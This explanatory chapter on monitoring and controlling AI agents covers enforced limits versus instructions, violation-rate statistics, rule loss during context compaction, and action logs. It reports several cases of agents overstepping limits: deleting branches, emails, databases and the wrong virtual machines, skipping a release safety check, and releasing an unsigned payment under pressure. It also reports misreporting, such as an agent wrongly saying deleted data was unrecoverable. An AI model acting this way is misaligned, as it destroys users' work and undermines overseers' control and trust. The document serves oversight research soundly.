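# Monitoring and Controlling the Actions of AI Agents

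## What an AI agent does, and why a well-behaved one still needs oversight

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Without tools, a model only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent's text can become a command that a computer carries out seconds later, often before anyone has read it. Each use of a tool is an action, or tool call. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and their results on one task. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions.

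Monitoring an agent means observing and recording what it does. Controlling it means having some way to prevent, stop or undo its actions. An agent needs both even when nobody is attacking it and it is trying to do what the user asked, because agents follow rules most of the time but not always, and people cannot correct actions they cannot see.

### The agent cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests an action, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message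 that doesn't request an action. Bolin notes that a single turn of conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The model only proposes actions, and ordinary software executes them. Before every action, that software can write a log entry, ask a person or refuse. The agent's actions are also separate from its closing message to the user. That message may be one line announcing a new file, but the real output is everything the agent changed on the machine along the way.

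### One rule, stated two ways

Programmers keep code in repositories and work on separate versions of it called branches. A local branch is stored on one person's machine, while a remote branch is stored on a shared server such as GitHub, where colleagues may depend on it. Suppose a deployer wants a rule that the agent must not delete remote branches.

As an instruction, the rule is a sentence in the prompt, or in a file of standing guidance that the software adds to the prompt. The model processes it with the rest of the prompt and usually proposes actions that comply. But if the model proposes a deletion anyway, the instruction doesn't stop the software from running the deletion.

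A server setting can enforce the rule. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists a rule named "Restrict deletions", which lets only users with bypass permission delete branches whose names match a chosen pattern. An agent without that permission can still send the delete command, but the server will reject it however the model interpreted its instructions. Force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history, can also delete branches, so the deployer needs GitHub's separate rule against force-pushing. The deletion restriction doesn't apply to an agent that works through the account of someone with bypass permission.

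Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users set limits closer to the agent, with rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the software ask first. Anthropic's documentation says these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." Programmers delete remote branches with a form of the "git push" command, so a rule denying that command would block the deletion, along with every ordinary push. But the rule compares text, so it misses the same command written in a different form. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the usual phrasing and is not a security boundary around the program. Even a limit enforced outside the model can therefore miss the action it was meant to block. The server's rule is stronger here because it applies to the deletion rather than to the wording of a command.

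Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin divide the design problem into two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The limits on what it can touch should hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Instructions can't guarantee that, because the model that has made the mistake is also the one that has to follow them.

Instructions are still useful because they reduce violations and let users express wishes that no server setting captures, such as "check with me if my request is unclear". But agents don't always follow them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, describes computer tasks that testers had made impossible to complete as intended. The model often worked around the obstacle without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it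 sometimes wrote the email itself from invented information and sent it.

An instruction can also drop out of the prompt. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a case in which a Meta researcher had connected another agent, OpenClaw, to her email. She told it to suggest deletions but take no action until she said so. Its memory system lost the instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk.

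### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action into four:

1. Overeager help. The agent has the user's goal right but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
2. Honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, as when it treats a shared resource as a private test copy.
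3. Planted instructions. An attacker hides text in a file or web page, and the text redirects the agent. The usual name for this is prompt injection.
4. A goal of the model's own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

This section focuses on overeager help and honest mistakes because both can happen without an attacker or bad intent. Anthropic also tuned its automated checker to these two causes, since it had real examples of both from internal testing.

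One example in Anthropic's post, adapted from its internal log of incidents, began with a request to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete every match. Only the last step was dangerous, since listing branches changes nothing and a competent programmer might also match names against a pattern. The user had not said what counted as old, or whether "branches" meant the local ones, the shared ones or both. The agent decided both questions itself and chose the interpretation that would do the most damage if it was wrong. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the command are that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

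Such cases are hard to catch because the agent seems to be solving problems sensibly throughout. In the same log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have been someone else's. In another case, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

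According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a user who approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them and deleted three others instead. The card also warns, eWeek reports, that the model can treat anything not explicitly prohibited as permitted. A deployer who relies on instructions alone would therefore have to think of every prohibition in advance.

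### Two arguments for oversight

The first argument is about quantity.

1. On any given action, an agent has some probability, above zero, of breaking a rule in its instructions.
2. Deployers let agents take very many actions.
3. Some violations do harm that a person or an enforced limit could have prevented, stopped or undone at acceptable cost.

The first two premises imply that violations will occur. If the probability of a violation per action is *p* and the number of actions is *N*, the expected number of violations is *N* × *p*. If violations are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For illustration, if *p* is one in a thousand and a task involves 300 actions, the expected number is 0.3 per task, and about 26% of tasks contain at least one violation. A company that runs a thousand such tasks should expect about 300 violations, even though the agent gets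 99.9% of its actions right.

The errors are probably not independent, since an agent that has misread a request may repeat the error for the rest of the task. Fewer tasks then go wrong, but those that do contain more errors, while the expected total number of errors stays the same.

When GPT-4 was the current model, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues pointed out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that developers cannot guarantee how a model will behave, and that rare failures compound over long sequences of actions. Models have improved enormously since then, but overreach has not declined steadily from one release to the next. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, while OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 still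 sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressions while carrying them out, which suggests that overeager help is not always an innocent misunderstanding.

Developers would struggle to show that *p* was low enough to ignore, even if it eventually became so, and the number of actions is growing. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a behavioural audit of around 100,000 model queries built on about 750 starting scenarios. Anthropic says this is far smaller than a full deployment and is certain to miss some very rare failures. The next section covers how to estimate the violation rate from limited tests.

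The third premise matters more than it seems to, because violations alone do not justify the expense of oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure game with a language model inside, where further supervision arguably gains little. It adds that developers can easily call an application harmless without having thought about it. An agent with access to a shared repository or a bank account clearly warrants oversight.

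The second argument is about visibility.

1. Nobody can correct an action, or learn from it, without finding out that it happened.
2. A deployer who keeps no record and watches nothing finds out only from the agent's own account or from the damage.
3. The agent's account can be wrong, and the damage can surface late or not at all.

A deployer who cannot see an agent's actions will fail to correct some of the bad ones and will keep using the set-up that produces them. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Promptly checking a list of the agent's purchases would have caught the mistake in time. An agent's own account of its actions can also be wrong. Huang describes an investor whose coding agent, made by the company Replit,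 deleted 1,206 executive records from a database. When he asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him that he could not.

If an agent takes *N* actions and breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of them, and people notice a fraction *d* of those violations, then about *N* × *p* × *d* violations reach the deployer's attention. When nobody is looking, *d* is close to zero and so is the number of reports, whether the agent breaks rules once in a million actions or once in ten. A deployer who says "we have had no problems" may have a very good agent or no monitoring, and can't tell which from the absence of reports. Yet people are tempted to give an agent wider permissions when they hear of no problems.

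Seeing everything an agent does would still not be enough, because an agent can produce far more text than anyone has time to read, and some mistakes cannot be undone however quickly someone spots them. The second argument supports monitoring, but the case for control requires the first.

### Authorised operations and unwanted outcomes

Users make requests in ordinary language and care about the outcome, but permissions cover the steps in between: which commands the agent may run, which files it may change, and which actions need the user's approval. Huang argues that oversight fails in this gap between what users want and what permissions control. A user can approve forty-seven reasonable operations in a row without ever being asked whether together they are leading to a result the user wants.

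The argument is good, but Huang's cases support it unevenly. In the Replit incident, the investor had written his key constraints in capital letters, and Huang blames the result on a long series of unchallenged steps. Yet deleting a table of live records is a recognisable operation, and a limit on that operation alone would have saved the data. A similar limit would have prevented the branch deletion. Somebody could also have blocked the key step in Huang's Amazon example, in which a coding tool chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage.

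The gap between what an agent does and what the user wanted matters more when no single step looks wrong. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging prepared to post it on GitHub's public snippet service. Reading the script was fine, and many users would let an agent use GitHub, but together the two steps could have published confidential code. Checks on single operations catch a good deal, but somebody also has to review the whole sequence of actions and compare the result with what the user wanted.

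### Oversight, control and the levels between them

Writers on AI often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood try to separate them. In their scheme, control is applied before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, remedying them and creating incentives to avoid future ones. They call the two combined "supervision". They stress that all oversight depends on being able to detect failures, and that oversight meant to prevent harm also needs some form of control.

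Manheim and Homewood admit that the distinction between oversight and control is not always sharp. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line can be seen as overseeing the line, or as a control within a larger system that includes the inspector. A deployer has to plan for both jobs at once, so "oversight" here has the wider sense of monitoring and control together, with someone responsible for using them. This is close to what they call supervision. "Control" here is also slightly wider than in their usage, since it includes undoing an action.

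Shavit and colleagues described several of the available measures early on, among them a ledger of the agent's actions, a second AI system that reviews the first, human approval for high-stakes steps, and time-outs after which the agent waits for a person to reauthorise it. Arranged by how far an agent may go before a person or an enforced limit intervenes, the levels of control run from loosest to tightest:

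- Record only: software stores every action, and people consult the record if something goes wrong.
- Review afterwards: a person or a program reads the record when the work is done and reverses what it can.
- Watch live and interrupt: someone follows the trajectory as it unfolds and can halt the agent.
- Automated check before the action: a program inspects each proposed action and either lets it run or blocks it.
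- Human approval before the action: the agent waits until a person says yes.
- Action made impossible: the agent lacks the tool or the permission, so no decision by the model can bring the action about.

A single agent can work at several of these levels at once. The level for each action depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. For example, a deployer who wants old branches cleaned up might let the agent list them freely, require approval before it deletes local ones, and set the server to block it from deleting shared ones.

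## Estimating how often an agent breaks a rule it was given

The argument from quantity depends on the violation rate, which is the share of runs or actions in which an agent breaks a rule from its instructions. A deployer has to estimate this rate by running the agent many times and counting violations, and the estimate depends heavily on what counts as one trial. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks that come with engineering rules, gives Claude Opus 4.8 scores between 64% and 70% on measures that award partial credit, but 19% on the strictest measure, which requires the agent to satisfy every item on a task's checklist. Rates per rule, per action and per run can differ several-fold even when all are correct, so a violation rate means little without its unit.

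### Why the same agent behaves differently from run to run

A language model writes an action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the tokens that begin a deletion command have a 2% probability at some point in a task, about one in fifty runs that reach that point will start a deletion command, even with the same model, request and rule. The runs then diverge further, because the model reads its earlier output and the results of its earlier actions before it writes the next action.

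A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most likely one, which should make every run identical, but in practice runs still differ. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it (reasoning models kept their default settings) and attributed the remaining variation to causes such as rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch and the scheduling of the calculations can both change the order. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one is chosen, and the text of the two runs then diverges.

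The wording of a task can also affect whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", and compared success on the paraphrases with success on the originals. Some models were much more sensitive to wording than others, and the newest were generally only modestly better. Surprisingly, most of the models handled tool failures well, though that seems like the harder problem.

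That test measured success at the task, but *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures rule-breaking more directly. It tested 12 open models on 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent cannot fully finish its task without breaking a rule, for a total of 13,968 runs. In some runs, the software told the agent not to stop until the task was fully done and sent it up to six automatic reminders. Agents broke rules more often under this pressure, but the source of the rule made a much larger difference. When the user had stated the rule, agents broke it in 4.7% of runs without the pressure and 8.5% with it. When the same rule was in an internal document that the agent had to open, they broke it in 32.2% of runs without the pressure and 43.6% with it.

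These averages combine very different models. When the rule was in a document and the pressure was applied, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The rates also don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary use, because every task with a rule forced a choice between the rule and the goal. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

How often an agent breaks a rule also depends on the people it deals with. *Concordat* (2026) reports on a customer-service agent that had to get an explicit yes before changing anything. When customers put pressure on it, an agent running on Anthropic's Haiku broke that rule in 29 of 128 runs (13, 9 and 7 in three repeats). When the customers were cooperative and nothing else changed, it broke the rule in none of 50 tasks. A violation rate therefore applies only to a model with particular instructions in a particular kind of situation.

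### Rules that lose influence as the context grows

A model's context is everything it reads before writing its next action, and it grows with every step. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following rules as the context grows. It ran 12 models through a scripted session of debugging a web application, in 4,416 trials. At the second turn, the model read a policy file containing eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the script prompted the model to write a summary of the incident, and a program checked that summary against all eight rules.

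Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B had only two violations in 363 trials. Gamage proposes that the policy file gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates, but also takes seriously the possibility that the model imitates its earlier replies. A model that has included the incident number in ten replies can copy its own example, but avoiding bullet points leaves no example to copy. Once the model has used bullet points, it can copy those too. The experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

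Those figures overstate the contrast between prohibitions and requirements. The fall from 73% to 33% is for one prohibition in one model, Mistral. In the same trials, Mistral's compliance with three of its other four prohibitions stayed at 87% or above at every depth, though its compliance with the ban on code blocks dropped to 53% by turn 25. Models also broke requirements. Qwen 3.5 ended its summary with a required marker in fewer than half of the trials at every depth. Gamage reports results for each rule for only four of the 12 models, and several of the other eight, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, were already old when the trials ran in spring 2026.

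A bigger doubt is whether formatting rules can stand in for security rules. Gamage deliberately chose rules that safety training doesn't touch, which makes the scoring clean but means nothing in the model's training reinforces them. A model may well keep following "never reveal a password" for longer than "never use bullet points". Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested this and calls it the immediate next experiment.

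In a different test, newer models followed a rule almost as well later in a conversation as they did early on, on average. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models one lasting rule at the start of a conversation, added several turns of related requests, and checked whether a later reply satisfied both the rule and the request. At turn 3, 90.9% of replies did, compared with 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, while DeepSeek V4 Flash produced none. Zhu and Yuan then tested the other six models up to turn 50 with rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. There were 72 replies at each of these turns, so the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 amounts to three replies. The models had no tools in these conversations, so an agent working through hundreds of commands might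 do worse.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the decline when there is one. In Gamage's data, the amount of text predicted failure, but the number of turns did not. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for task success, which fell as the number of dependent steps grew. Padding the context did not steepen the decline, and compressing it made matters worse. Both studies could be right, since they measured different things. Deployers still have reason to be wary of shortening the context to solve the problem, because doing so can drop a rule.

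### Rules that vanish and rules that stay in view

Like Codex, most agent software shortens long conversations. It has the model write a summary and continue from that, which is called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) checked whether the summaries that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote during long programming tasks included three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two were missing by the tenth, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6.

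Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given instructions along the way. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A plausible reason is that a summary records what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not touch. It can also recover the goal from the files it has written, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

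The best-known case of this kind involves Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent lost her instruction to wait. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which cites a reported email-deletion incident as its motivation, recreates the sequence in a test. A user asked an agent for suggestions and told it "don't act until I tell you to", and at first the agent complied. The compaction summary then left out this condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

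An agent that loses a rule is more likely to break it, but won't always do so. In one comparison from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), two models received the same summary, which omitted a ban on suspending accounts. One stopped to request approval, and the other suspended five accounts. Salle and colleagues did not show that lost rules caused the cheating they saw, because the cheating began before the first summary in their runs.

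The case of Replit's agent, which deleted a database in 2025, looks different because the agent acted "despite instructions forbidding it", in the words of Rabanser and colleagues. One incident can't show what the model was responding to, but tests suggest that agents commonly break rules that are visible to them. Lee and colleagues found that in 98.3% of the cases where an agent under pressure violated a rule from a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the workplace tools. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Zhu and Yuan used a separate copy of the conversation to ask models that had just broken a rule to restate it, and the models could do so in 88.6% of cases.

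In an example from Lee and colleagues, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. The agent, running on Gemma 4 12B, stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automatic reminder, it noted that an exception for re-sending payments returned by a bank did not apply, then used that exception to release the money anyway. When the user had stated the signature rule in the request, the same model withheld the payment through all six reminders.

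Repeating the rule should work well against the kind of failure Yue describes, but it can do less for an agent that already knows the rule. Zhu and Yuan found that reinstating the rule fully repaired 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and between 67% and 100% of failures in each of the other models that had them.

### Consistency and safety in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to measure unreliability in agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each agent attempted every task five times on GAIA, which has 165 research and file-handling tasks, and on a version of τ-bench with 26 customer-service tasks. The team then computed twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

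The metric closest to the run-to-run problem is outcome consistency. If *s* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores (2*s* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all *T* tasks:

Outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*s* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The formula measures how consistent the agent is, regardless of whether it succeeds. This makes sense if the aim is to know in advance what an agent will do, because a deployer can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks.

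Safety, in a narrow sense that covers only broken constraints and their consequences, has its own formula:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

A language model read the agents' trajectories, marked violations of constraints such as verifying a customer's identity, and rated the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks.

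Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because the violations that matter most are rare and severe, and an average hides them. If safety were one of four equal parts, a 1% chance of catastrophe would lower the total by 0.0025, which is too little to notice. They prefer to treat safety as a hard constraint, so that high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in safety. The safety score also involves some averaging, as the 0.99 example shows, so a deployer would want to see the violation rate and the severity separately, and the study reports both.

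Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, and overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Violations fell markedly in the newest models, and most of those that remained were low or moderate in severity. Violations can fall while consistency stays low because an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next without breaking a rule on either. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, so some of the improvement may reflect better arithmetic more than closer adherence to rules.

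Later models still often break rules when a benchmark gives them the chance. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found a violation in 918 of 2,304 runs, or 40%. The four best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, broke a rule in 22% to 24% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in more than half of its runs and ranked below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not estimates of how often the models break rules in everyday office work.

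Measuring how often an agent breaks a rule requires checking its actions as well as the final result. In the first round of the *Concordat* test with pushy customers, the agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and 8 of those still earned full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

### From a small rate to a likely violation

If each action independently has probability *p* of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one violation in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At a violation rate of 0.1% per action, this chance passes 5% after 52 actions and 50% after 693, and reaches 63% after 1,000.

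A rate of 0.1% per action is a plausible assumption. In Lee and colleagues' runs without added pressure, agents broke user-stated rules 4.7% of the time, and the median run contained 22 tool calls. Spread evenly over those calls, this is roughly 0.2% per action for a single rule. The tasks were designed to cause trouble, so the rate per rule may be lower in real use, but a real deployer also has more than one rule that an agent could break.

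Clustering can greatly change the chance of seeing at least one violation. If violations come in bursts of 20 at the same average rate of 0.1%, a stretch of 1,000 actions still contains one violation on average, but the chance of at least one drops from 63% to about 5%. The deployer sees no violations in about 19 stretches out of 20, then gets twenty at once. Correlation between agents is worse still, because a company's agents often run on the same model, and a situation that causes one to break the rule is likely to make the others break it around the same time.

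### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate per run is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make this result still less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

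| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A deployer who tries an agent five times and sees no violations has learned very little. Showing that the violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, or about 4,700 runs if there is one. Research budgets rarely cover this many. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, ran each model five times on each of 26 τ-bench tasks, for a total of 130 runs per model. Even if a model committed no violations in those runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

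A violation rate depends on whether it is measured per run or per action. If each run contains 1,000 actions, a rate of 0.1% per run corresponds to about one violation per million actions. Testing a given number of runs is much more demanding than testing the same number of actions, and a deployer should test in whichever unit the decision concerns.

Correlation is a more serious problem for this bound than for the compounding formula, because it makes a deployer overconfident. Ten runs of one scenario provide less information than one run each of ten scenarios. The standard correction in survey statistics counts *n* runs as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. For example, if 3,000 clean runs consist of 300 scenarios with ten runs each and the correlation is 0.5, they count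 as about 545 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. With perfect correlation, they count as 300 and the bound is 1%.

Anthropic's behavioural audit of Opus 4.6 had around 100,000 queries but only about 750 starting scenarios. If an audit with those numbers had found no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.003% if every query were independent, and 0.4% if all the queries from one scenario always had the same outcome. The correct bound would lie somewhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

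No correction helps if the tests leave out the situations that cause violations. The *Concordat* agent completed 50 tasks with cooperative customers without breaking the rule, which implies an upper bound of 5.8% on its violation rate. With customers who pushed, the same agent broke the rule in 23% of runs, about four times that bound. The bound was valid for cooperative customers, but not for all customers. Test scenarios therefore need to include impatient users, missing files, blocked steps and long sessions, in roughly the proportions the agent will meet. A deployer who doesn't know those proportions should report a separate rate for each situation.

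### Whether better models will make the problem disappear

Violations fell markedly in the newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. If that trend continues, they could eventually become too rare to worry about.

The harm depends on *N* × *p*, and *N* is growing. If the rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05% while the number of actions doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the expected number of violations is still one, and the chance of at least one is still 63%. People give longer tasks to agents they trust, so agents tend to take more actions as models improve. Instructions can also increase *N*. In Lee and colleagues' study, pressing agents to keep going until they finished raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41.

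The objection has merit if violation rates fall faster than use grows. A tenfold drop in *p* with a doubling of *N* would cut violations to a fifth. The evidence so far is mixed, with large improvements on some measures, while some new models do worse than their predecessors on others. A deployer's total risk could also grow even as *N* × *p* shrinks, because an agent trusted with access to payments and production systems can do more harm with one mistake than an earlier agent could with ten.

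Rabanser and colleagues answer a more general version of the objection, that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They grant that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent. But two imperfect models with the same success rate can differ in consistency. One might fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a deployer can identify and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

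Lower violation rates are also harder to verify. Confirming that a model's rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs without a violation, compared with about 3,000 for 0.1%. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a different set of tools can raise or lower the rate, so strictly speaking the count starts again after each change. Few deployers will run 30,000 tests before every update, which is a good reason to put an enforced limit on the few actions for which even one violation would be unacceptable.

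## Recording actions so that someone can see what happened

Researchers could count the violations in tests such as *Concordat* because they had a record of every action. In real work, the deployer has to create that record. An ordinary database log may show that an entry changed without showing which agent changed it, on whose behalf, or whether anything checked the change first.

### What a useful record holds

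A useful record of an action covers which agent acted, for whom, under what authority, with what inputs, what changed, and which checks ran. Suppose a shop instructs an agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing a delivery address, and a customer asks it to redirect order 512. In this invented log, agent A7 takes every action on that customer's behalf:

| Time | Action and inputs | Authority | What changed | Identity check |
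|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read order 512 | Read access to orders | Nothing | Not needed |
| 10:02:19 | Set address on order 512 to 9 Mill Lane | Write access to orders, but only after the identity check | Address, from 4 Hill Road to 9 Mill Lane | Not run |
| 10:02:40 | Ask customer for date of birth | Permission to message customers | Nothing | Started |
| 10:03:05 | Compare answer with account | Read access to accounts | Nothing | Passed |

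The parcel will go to the right place. If the agent ends by telling the customer that it has confirmed their identity and updated the address, that is true. But it changed the address 46 seconds before confirming who was asking, and it would have done the same for a thief who had the order number. The database looks the same as if the agent had followed the rule, so a reviewer can see the violation only from the order of the lines and the entry "not run".

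This happens in tests too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of simulated airline customer service in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke a policy even when the database ended up correct.

The authority column has to record more than software permissions. Agent A7 had write access to orders, but the condition on that access existed only as an instruction, so a log of permissions alone would show an authorised change. A blank in the checks column could mean that a check passed silently or that it never ran. The trace format that Im uses marks each check as disabled, skipped, executed or not reached. A check counts as executed only if its entry points to evidence, such as a particular tool call.

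### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) provides the usual framework for this subject. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and proposes three kinds of measure to increase it. It assigns most of the work to the company that runs an agent, or the model inside it, as a service. That company is often the model's developer. This section calls it the "provider" because the deployer may be one of its customers.

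| Measure | Who can operate it | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The provider attaches it, and banks, websites, regulators or other agents read it | That an agent is involved, and perhaps which one | What the agent did elsewhere |
| Real-time monitoring | The provider, or a tool's owner for its own tool | Clear rule-breaking and unusual activity as it happens | Harm that nobody can recognise until later |
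| Activity log | The provider, or a tool's owner for its own tool | Past actions and their inputs, for tracing a cause | Whatever nobody chose to record |

An identifier can be as simple as a label in the header of a request to a website. It can also point to a specific agent and link to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card might list test results for the underlying model, the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running a financial scam, it could take the identifier from the transactions, find the card, and ask the provider to investigate or shut the agent down. This works only if the identifier is genuine, so unique identifiers may need cryptographic proof of where the agent came from.

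Real-time monitoring can work without storing what the agent did, just as a messaging service can delete abusive posts without keeping its users' chats. But it requires immediate decisions, so it suits clear rules such as a spending cap. Logs help with problems that emerge slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period. Each decision might look reasonable at the time, and bias might become visible only later, when many decisions are examined together.

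The 2024 paper presented these measures as options to study, not to adopt immediately. Some of the pieces now exist. Researchers have built formats, such as Im's, that record which checks ran, and tools for searching old records. Governments have begun to track the tools that developers publish for agents. A common standard for the records is less advanced. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen were still calling for a shared format listing the model called, the tools used and the data accessed, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*.

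### Who can see what

A provider that runs an agent for its users can in principle see every input and output. But many deployers build their own agent and only send requests to a provider's model. The provider often can't group those requests into sessions, because they don't have to identify the task they belong to. Each request usually repeats the conversation so far, which helps the provider match them until the software shortens the conversation, hands part of the work to a second agent, or sends some requests to another company's model. Anthropic's study of agent use examined such traffic one tool call at a time. Some providers also promise business customers not to keep logs.

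The deployer knows the task and can record everything its agent does inside its own systems. It can't see what happens after an email or payment leaves those systems, or whether the same model is making the same mistake at other companies. The owner of an outside tool sees only the calls to that tool. In Anthropic's case, where a script was bound for GitHub's public snippet service, the file system would have recorded an ordinary read and GitHub an ordinary post, and only someone with both records could have connected the two actions.

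People on the other side of an interaction may see less than any of these. Chan's own summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that they might not know they are dealing with an agent. An identifier attached by the provider would tell them, but when users run an agent on their own hardware, there is no provider to attach one. A bank could refuse agents without a valid identifier, but an agent could get past that rule by clicking and typing on the bank's website as a person would.

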